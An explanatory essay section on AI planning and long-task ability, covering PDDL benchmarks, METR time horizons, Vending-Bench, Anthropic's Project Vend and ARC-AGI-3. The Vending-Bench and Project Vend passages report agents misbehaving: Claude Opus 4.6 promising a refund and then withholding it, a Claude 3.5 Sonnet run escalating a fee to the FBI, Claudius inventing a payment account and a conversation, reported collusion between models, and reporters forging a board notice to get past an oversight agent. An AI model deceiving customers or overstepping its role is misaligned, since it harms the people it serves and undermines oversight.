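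Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, compared with 234 for the best planner in a field that included competition winners. GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as the planner LAMA when it stopped at its first plan. The models also produced some valid plans with more than 500 steps, although a single wrong step makes a plan invalid. They wrote out their reasoning, as a person would also need to do for a plan that long.

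Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is small, and the ranking depends on the choice of domains. GPT-5 and LAMA had nearly the same total but were good at different things:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | What the plan has to do | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange towers of blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 |
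| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern with robots | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and send data with planetary rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares, without pulling | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 |
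| Total | | 204 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-5 solved 83 tasks in Childsnack and Spanner combined, including all 45 in Spanner, while LAMA solved 33. In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 and GPT-5 solved 122. The trick in Spanner is to pick up every spanner the agent passes, because the agent can only walk forwards and can use each spanner only once. The tasks are easy for a person, who sees this quickly, but a general planner can easily walk past a spanner it will need later. The language models did poorly in Rovers and Sokoban.

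A simple recipe may also explain a result in *SafeGen-LLM* (February 2026). GPT-5.2 solved all 48 large Blocksworld tasks and all 48 tasks in Grippers, a domain in which robots carry objects between rooms. With a limit of five minutes per task, the planner Fast Downward solved 13 of the Blocksworld tasks and 7 of the Grippers tasks, while another planner, OPTIC, solved 22 and 31. The researchers had deliberately picked tasks that were hard for classical planners, but in both domains a simple recipe can solve tasks of any size. The result shows that GPT-5.2 can carry out long plans without mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that the model can solve problems that require a real search.

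Planners still need much less hardware. LAMA used one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory, for at most 30 minutes per task. DeepSeek R1, an open model in the same comparison, needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes or more of memory on specialised chips, and it solved only 157 tasks. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test whether the models could find the shortest plans. A model that relies on recipes would do worse on such a test, because a recipe usually includes steps that a particular problem doesn't need.

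### What happens when the names change

Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string to test how much the models relied on familiar words. GPT-5 dropped from 205 solved tasks to 152, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 245 to 231. Names still helped, but Gemini, the best model, lost only about 6% of its successes without them, whereas GPT-4 had lost nearly all of its successes on Mystery Blocksworld.

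With scrambled names, an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved only slightly fewer tasks overall but wrote much longer chains of reasoning. It solved more tasks in some domains, going from 21 to 28 in Blocksworld. It attempted each task only once, so some of that difference may be luck.

Models also sometimes recognised a familiar domain despite the random names, because renaming preserves the pattern of preconditions and effects. A model that recognises Blocksworld can use what it has read about it, so the test can't completely separate reasoning from memory. Still, recognising a domain from its structure takes some reasoning, and knowing the domain doesn't supply the plan for a particular arrangement of 100 blocks.

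Other tests of disguised tasks have given much more erratic results. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested newer models on 600 Mystery Blocksworld tasks from PlanBench. The Chinese model GLM-5 solved 82.0%, Claude 4.6 solved 60.5% and GPT-5.2 solved only 6.2%. On Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane, GLM-5 dropped to 23.2% and GPT-5.2 rose to 42.3%.

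GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be much worse at these small puzzles than o1-preview was in 2024. Its lower score is more likely due to the settings, especially how long the model could reason before answering. A low score from a single setup is weak evidence that a model can't plan. A similar problem came up in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs.

### Knowing what is impossible

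A planner needs to find only one route to a goal, but it has to rule out every route to be sure that the goal is impossible. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 small Blocksworld tasks unsolvable by adding an impossible condition to each goal. o1-preview recognized 27 of them as unsolvable but wrote a full plan for 54 others.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that this may be a separate ability. The paper uses ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark with eight kinds of question about planning problems and 130 questions of each kind. Some are about single steps, such as which actions are possible now or what will be true after a given action. Others require considering every situation that could arise, such as whether a fact can ever become true or which facts are landmarks.

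They then used a statistical method from educational testing to ask how many abilities would explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. The model that gave the best balance of fit and simplicity had two. In it, the chance of a correct answer is

σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two parts multiply, a strength in one can't make up for a weakness in the other. If the first part is 0.9 and the second is 0.1, the chance of success is only 0.09.

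Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, because it matters most for questions about single steps and for checking plans. They call the second structural enumeration, because it matters most for questions about which situations are reachable and which facts are landmarks. Larger models and models that reasoned step by step were much better at operational reasoning. Structural enumeration hardly changed, even when the models had files for recording dead ends and situations they had already explored.

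In a further experiment by Huang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B answered 57% of one type of reachability question correctly when it reasoned step by step, and 70% when they gave it a complete list of what was reachable. When they asked it to write a program to produce such a list, it got only 35%, mostly because it put the rules into the program incorrectly or listed the situations wrongly. So the model could often use the list but couldn't reliably produce it. On the hardest questions, about which actions can never become possible, even the complete list only raised its score from 7% to 10%.

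The study tested only open models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable connections in the network). The largest models are far bigger and were trained differently, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have abilities the smaller ones lack. The finding that structural enumeration does not improve with scale is therefore well supported only for small and medium-sized models.

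Poor enumeration does fit some of the failures of larger models. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can never come out, so the player has to notice when a push would make the goal unreachable. GPT-5 solved a third of the Sokoban tasks, but the planner LAMA solved fewer than half, so Sokoban is hard for planners too. Poor enumeration also wouldn't obviously explain the models' low scores in Rovers.

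### Plans for satellites

PDDL problems are neatly defined, but real schedules also have to obey physical limits. *AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on planning for spacecraft. The satellites had limited power and storage and needed time to turn from one target to the next. The models worked as agents that could look up orbits, write Python programs and see which actions broke the rules. They had up to two hours for each case.

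In one task, the agents had to share out time on Deep Space Network antennas, which communicate with distant spacecraft. The score measures how much of its requested time each mission fails to get, with extra weight on missions that get very little, so lower is better. The agents scored between 0.53 and 0.59. Simple scheduling rules scored almost 0.9, while a specialised optimisation program reached 0.30 by searching combinations much more thoroughly.

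The agents did better than the reference programs on a task that required pairs of photographs of the same place, taken from different angles a short time apart. The reference programs found no valid pairs. Several agents worked out that they had to plan both photographs together, and the best of them covered 18% of the targets.

Another task was to connect ground stations on different continents. Nearly all the agents looked for one satellite that both stations could see at the same time, but the curvature of the Earth usually makes that impossible. DeepSeek V3.2 found no such satellite and concluded that the task was infeasible. This was the opposite of o1-preview's mistake, because DeepSeek ruled out an achievable goal after considering only one way to reach it. Kat Coder Pro was the only agent to try passing the signal through a chain of satellites, and it succeeded in two of five cases.

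Sometimes the agents had the knowledge they needed but acted too soon. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to photograph large regions in strips. It chose the strips before looking at the satellites' paths and covered nothing. After the researchers switched on a planning mode and told it to think about how to divide up the regions, it worked out that the strips should run north to south and covered 8%.

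These were mostly cheaper models, and each was tested on only five cases per task. The researchers had written most of the reference programs themselves, without much tuning, and gave them about 20 minutes per run. Stronger models did better in a later version of the paper, renamed *AstroAgentBench*. Wang and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the best agents matched or beat the reference programs on several kinds of task.

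### How much of Kambhampati's thesis survives?

The best reasoning models can now do more than retrieve plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 new tasks in which every name was a random string, and a plan recalled from similar problems would almost certainly contain a wrong step. These models can also write more words when a problem is harder, so the argument about fixed computation per word doesn't apply to them. Retrieval still explains part of their success, since GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks when the names changed. These results don't show whether a network looks ahead internally before it writes anything.

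At least some models appear able to check plans. In the ACPBench-Hard study, Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, correctly answered 93% of the questions about checking plans. GPT-4 correctly judged only 59% of the plans in PlanBench, but the tests are different, so the gap isn't an exact measure of progress.

Kambhampati's practical advice to check a model's plans with an external validator has held up much better. Even the best models fail on many tasks, and a long plan with one wrong step can look just like a valid one. A validator finds the error with very little computation, and its feedback can also help the model correct the plan. When Valmeekam and colleagues connected o1-preview to a verifier, its score on the large Blocksworld tasks rose from 24% to 98% within seven rounds. On Sokoban, it rose from 13% to 44%.

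For problems that can be expressed in PDDL, it often works even better to have the language model write the problem in PDDL and a planner search for the solution. Jiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this. With the planner Fast Downward, it solved 87.3% of the Mystery Blocksworld tasks, more than any of the much larger models that planned alone. By September 2026, according to *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were close to perfect at writing files that a planner could use for most classical problems. They were less reliable with PDDL 2.1, which adds numbers and time. Planners often accepted PDDL 2.1 files that did not match the original problem.

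This limits what a verifier can guarantee. If the model leaves out a road that the courier needs, the planner will find no plan, which reveals the error. But if the model writes down the wrong address, the planner will return a valid plan for delivering the parcel to that address.

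## Can they carry a task through over days or months?

A validator rejects a 500-step plan if a single step is wrong. People who work on something for a week also make mistakes, but they notice and correct many of them. An AI agent can correct mistakes too, because it receives the result of each action. The length of the tasks it can finish therefore depends on how often it makes mistakes and how many of them it corrects.

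### The argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in talks in 2023 that language models were bound to go wrong in long answers. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose each step has a small chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back. The chance that the answer is still right after *n* steps is then

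(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If the error rate per step, *e*, is 0.01, all 100 steps of a task succeed only about 37% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to an agent's actions.

The weak point is the assumption that the model can never get back. If it catches and repairs a share *c* of its mistakes, only the rest do lasting damage, and the chance of success becomes

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

If the agent repairs nine errors in ten, the chance of a lasting error falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 per step:

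| Number of steps | No repairs | Nine errors in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

An agent that corrects nine in ten of its errors can take about ten times as many steps as one that corrects none, with the same chance of success. LeCun's formula is correct, but it is little use for predicting how an agent will perform until someone measures how many errors the agent leaves uncorrected.

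There is some evidence that AI models have become better at recovering from mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that models could do much longer tasks than before. They thought this was mainly because the models were more reliable and adapted better to their mistakes, though better reasoning and tool use also helped.

The formula leaves out some limits on repair. An agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it, and an agent that has misunderstood the task may check its work against the same misunderstanding. Some mistakes are also hard to undo, as when a courier posts a key through a stranger's letterbox. Even when a repair is possible, it takes time.

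### How METR measures the length of a task

Kwa and colleagues did this work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They use a measure called the time horizon, in which a task's difficulty is based on how long it takes a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow person affects less than the ordinary kind. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

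chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the human time for the task and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon, because when *t* equals *H* the fraction is 1/2.

Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks that take people half an hour, two thirds of one-hour tasks, a third of four-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks. The curve that fits these results has *k* = 1 and *H* = 2 hours, so the agent's 50% time horizon is two hours. Its 80% horizon is only half an hour, so anyone who needed it to succeed four times in five would have to give it much shorter tasks than the two-hour figure suggests.

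A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Running for longer doesn't raise the horizon either, because an agent that solves a thousand separate one-hour maths problems has still only done one-hour tasks. METR wants tasks that are hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another problem.

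METR's results for GPT-5 don't fit a simple picture of compounding errors. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came from random slips, it should have succeeded about half the time on nearly all these tasks. So on many of them, the outcome depended on whether GPT-5 had what the task required, and another attempt would have made no difference.

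### From two hours to a working week

Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a larger set of tasks and found faster growth since 2024, with a doubling time of 89 days.

Some forecasters who worked with these figures expected slower progress. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes predicting in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who had since joined METR, considered the forecast much too conservative.

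Cotra also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the suite had few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, only 31 took people eight hours or more, and none took over 30. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent mostly fails, and the suite had few of those left for the best agents. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

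The horizons also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) estimated in March that reasonable alternatives to the standard curve would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and could double their 80% horizons. The standard curve is sensitive to failures on very easy tasks, which flatten it and widen the gap between the two horizons.

Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time humans need. For tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So part of the earlier growth was easier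 to achieve than the recent gains, which were over lengths at which longer tasks are harder.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and the models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The doubling time for task length was about 3.6 months.

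The new suite deals with the shortage of long tasks, but most of its human times are estimates, because few people will spend a week on a test task and those who try may fail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated how uncertainty in human times affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be as short as about 17 hours or as long as about 92. The rapid growth is therefore well supported, but the estimate of a work week is rough.

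The figure also comes mostly from tasks that METR designed to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, so they are better defined than most jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about the tasks their own staff give to AI. According to Faisal's account, models completed tasks 80% of the time at a length of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes, after an adjustment, at OpenAI. Naam's extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

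Some of that gap comes from how the comparison was made. Naam, an author and investor, estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on a different index, and some of the tasks that staff assigned may have been impossible. The people in METR's tests also started without any background, which METR likens to being a new hire or freelancer, so work that took them two hours might take an employee who knew the code far less. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of more than 30, and OpenAI reported that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. A horizon of a work week doesn't mean that a model can do a week of an employee's work.

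### A simulated year of selling snacks

METR's tasks end when the agent submits its result, but a business keeps running, and a bad purchase in March leaves less money in April. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents on long jobs, uses a simple simulated business as a benchmark called Vending-Bench 2. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers, bargains with them by email, orders stock, sets prices and answers complaints. Demand changes with the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

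According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, the second version added dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Each model plays the year five times, and its score is the average.

A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. The model can see only about 69,000 tokens at a time, roughly the length of a short novel, and the harness removes older messages to make room. The model therefore has to write notes and set reminders to keep track of information over several months. Payments can't be reversed, so some mistakes are permanent.

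In spring 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an average balance of $7,204 in the simulated vending game, compared with $6,144 for GPT-5.4, $5,634 for the Chinese model GLM-5.1 and $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs had reported about $8,000 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a newer average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in the competitive version of the game, but a balance earned against rivals isn't comparable with the earlier figures.

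All of these models made money over a simulated year, which agents could not reliably do in early 2025. When Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced the first version, every model they tested failed in some runs. One run failed because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly assumed that an order had arrived. When it found that it couldn't stock the machine, it decided to close the business. The simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, which the agent tried to report to the FBI as a crime.

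The stronger models in the second version keep using their tools properly until the end of the year, and they differ mostly in how well they trade. GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid before agreeing the details of the order, and the supplier had gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda at $2.40 each, which left little room for profit. Gemini 3 Pro did better largely because it kept looking for suppliers with reasonable prices. Opus 4.6 made more money than either, partly by dishonest means. It told a customer that a refund was on its way and then decided not to send it. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, so this wasn't a failure by the benchmark's measure, but a real shop that treated customers this way would soon have had problems.

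### Is $7,000 a good result?

Andon Labs has offered two benchmarks for comparison, and they give opposite impressions. For the first version, it gave one person who had never played before five hours, and that person ended with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged more than $2,200 in the same version, so a model had apparently beaten the human baseline as early as February 2025, despite the runs that failed.

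One person's first attempt is very weak evidence of what people can do. A second player might have made several times as much money, and the first would probably have improved with practice. The first player also spent only five hours running a business that the models ran over thousands of messages.

For the second version, Andon Labs calculated what a player with a good strategy could earn by finding the most profitable products, bargaining hard over prices and keeping the machine well stocked. Such a player would make $206 a day for 302 days, or about $62,000, and end with roughly $63,000 including the starting money. The remaining two months or so allow time to find the right products and suppliers. Sonnet 4.6 reached about 11% of the $63,000.

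Nobody has played out that strategy. The calculation comes from people who built the simulation and know what sells in it, whereas a player would have to work this out from noisy sales figures while some of the suppliers were lying. An experienced shopkeeper might make $63,000, or only $15,000. The $63,000 figure shows that the simulation contains far more profit than the models found, but not that people would find it. Epoch AI's description of the benchmark nevertheless treats the figure as skilled human performance.

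The two standards differ by a factor of about 75, and the rules changed between versions, so a number between them would not be a sensible estimate of human ability. Having a few dozen people play the second version several times each would settle the question, but a simulated year takes a person a long time to play.

### Project Vend: the same job with real customers

Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic have also tested an AI on the job in the real world. In Project Vend, which began in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the messaging service Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

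Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. After somebody asked for a tungsten cube, it stocked up on metal cubes and sold them at a loss. For a while, it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. At the end of March it invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, and the next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

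Customers also talked Claudius into giving discounts. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop, but within days it was offering discounts again.

Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025, with shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had a system for tracking customers and orders, and an inventory that showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also gave it a procedure that required it to look up prices and delivery times before promising anything. Weekly losses became rare. Because the models and the tools changed together, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, but Anthropic thought the procedures had helped a great deal.

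A second agent, which Anthropic called Seymour Cash, helped much less. It acted as chief executive and was supposed to keep Claudius to its financial targets. When Claudius asked to be lenient with a customer, Seymour Cash approved about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on Claude, so they were probably inclined to make the same mistakes. In the earlier formula, a checker like this adds little to *c*, the share of errors that get repaired.

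The shop did much worse among strangers. Late in 2025, the Wall Street Journal let Claudius and its chief executive run a kiosk in the newspaper's offices. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and ruined itself with purchases that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters had persuaded Claudius to give its goods away, and when the chief executive tried to stop this, they produced a forged document saying that the board had suspended it. These customers were trying to break the system, which ordinary office workers might not do. But a real shop can't choose its customers, and anyone who learned that it gave things away would have good reason to try to get more.

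### What still breaks long tasks

Poor memory does not seem to be the main reason agents fail on long tasks. In the first Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between when a run failed and when the model's memory filled up. Later models have got through a whole year with notes and reminders, although they can see only a small part of the year's messages at any one time. Memory still matters for details, such as what an item cost, and Project Vend's inventory was a simple way to keep track of them.

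In the simulation, poor choices now seem to be the larger problem. A model that pays $2.40 for a can of soda in January could do better in February by asking another supplier, even without a better memory. Early bad choices also compound in a way that LeCun's formula doesn't capture, because money lost on the first order isn't available for the second. Nobody has yet separated the causes properly, for example by giving the same model a complete record of the year, or a list of honest suppliers, and comparing the balances.

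The agents also drifted from their goal when they dealt with real customers. Claudius was told to make a profit but kept giving things away, usually because someone asked nicely or made an argument that sounded fair. Developers train these models to be helpful to whoever is talking to them, but a shopkeeper often has to refuse customers. The change that helped most was making Claudius follow a procedure before it answered, which gave customers less opportunity to change its mind.

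## Can they work out an unfamiliar environment without instructions?

The agents in Vending-Bench were told from the start that they were running a business and that the goal was to make money. Animals rarely get that much help. A rat in a new arena has to explore to find out whether there is food and where. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from March 2026, puts AI models in a similar position by giving them small video games without instructions. The best models scored below 1% that spring, and by November one scored 100%.

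### From still puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3 is the third in a series of tests based on Chollet's idea of intelligence as the efficiency of learning new skills. In each puzzle of the first test, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). AI systems did badly for years. But in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

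ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second.

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests, doubts that such scores still show how well a model handles unfamiliar problems. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its launch paper for the third test, describes a puzzle on which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC uses those numbers for those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code, so the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train models on them.

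### A game with no stated goal

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click a cell, and the game waits for each move. There are no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned so far.

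In the game cd82, the screen shows a container and, in the top left corner, a pattern. One key turns the container and another dips it in paint. To finish a level, the player must turn the container the right way before dipping it, so that the paint reproduces the pattern. Nobody tells the player any of this. At launch, the instructions for AI models began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and then only explained how to reply.

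The game cd82 requires all four abilities the foundation wanted to test. The player has to explore by pressing keys to see what they do, then form a model of the game that predicts what the next press will do. The player also has to set a goal, which means guessing that the pattern in the corner is something to copy. Finally, the player has to plan the turns and dips, and change the plan if the paint ends up in the wrong place.

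### What counts as human performance?

The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Each person had 90 minutes, with about 20 minutes per game, and earned a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first try.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that a few people solved each one, not that most people can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) ended with every level solved. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* raised the same problem with the previous test, arguing that the average person scored about 53%, not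 the 100% shown on the leaderboard.

The standard for efficiency has also changed since the launch. It was originally the second-best of ten first-time players on each level, so one lucky early choice could set it. In April 2026 ARC Prize replaced this with the median player among those who completed the level, and revised the launch paper to match. Its September analysis of GPT-6 Astra also used the median. ARC Prize put the effect on scores at about half a percentage point, and the launch-day scores moved less. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from the 0.25% reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* to 0.50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.37% to 0.40%.

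The pseudonymous critic momom2 pointed out in *momom2's Shortform* that even the median leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### How much did the scoring formula lower the early scores?

A model gets points only for levels it completes. If the human standard for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, it scores

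(*h*/*a*)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. A model that takes twice as many actions as the standard scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with six levels, the weights are 1 to 6, which add up to 21. A model that matches people on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and then gets stuck scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/21, or about 7%, although it has finished a third of the levels.

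Squaring penalises trial and error. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning agent used a small neural network to predict which clicks would change the screen. It completed 18 levels but needed 255,964 actions, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025).

The formula makes early results look worse than a count of levels would. On a game called ar25, Claude Opus 4.7 completed one of eight levels but scored 0.15%. The first level is worth 1/36 of the game's score, or 2.8%, and Opus lost most of that because it took about four times as many actions as the standard.

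However, the models scored close to zero mainly because they rarely got past the first levels, not because of the formula. The foundation stops a model that uses more than five times the standard number of actions on a level, so a completed level scores at least 4%. If *h*/*a* weren't squared, it would score at least 20%. Squaring can therefore have reduced a score by a factor of five at most, and without it GPT-5.5's 0.43% would have been about 2% at most.

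### How models failed in the spring

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found three common kinds of failure in 160 replays by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. ARC Prize wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In the cd82 environment, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth step and observed another key applying paint by its sixth. It never combined these actions to copy the pattern, and it scored 0%.

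Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. In ls20, the player carries a symbol around a map and has to transform it until it matches another object. GPT-5.5 misidentified the game as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and wasted its moves testing that idea.

Finally, a model could win a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions, only about a third more than the human standard, but it played on the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. Anyone who had seen only the first level would have thought Opus understood the game, just as a visitor might have thought Morgan's dog understood latches.

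Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and stick to it when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any of them.

Some of GPT-5.5's trouble may have come from the test. ARC Prize reported in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (1 June 2026) that GPT and Gemini models had been replying with only the name of an action. The harness carried each reply forward to the next turn, so a model that wrote no notes kept none of its ideas. It would tend to keep returning to other theories after settling on one. ARC Prize changed the instructions to make this clearer, but it didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000.

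### From 1.5% to 100%

Progress was slow until the end of June and then extremely fast:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, harness that keeps its reasoning | 99.9% |
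| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The foundation doesn't publish the 55 semi-private games, but it has to send them to the developers' servers when it tests their models. The October and November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness.

Opus 5 was the first model to do well on a substantial share of the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it completed five public games that no model had beaten before. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 there too, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle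 with common mechanics but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on games of the same type. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the weak result on one game might be an isolated case, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games.

Both could be right, since practice on similar games may well teach a model to explore and test its ideas. But the people in San Francisco were new to this kind of game, and a model that has had such practice is not, even if it has never seen the particular game before.

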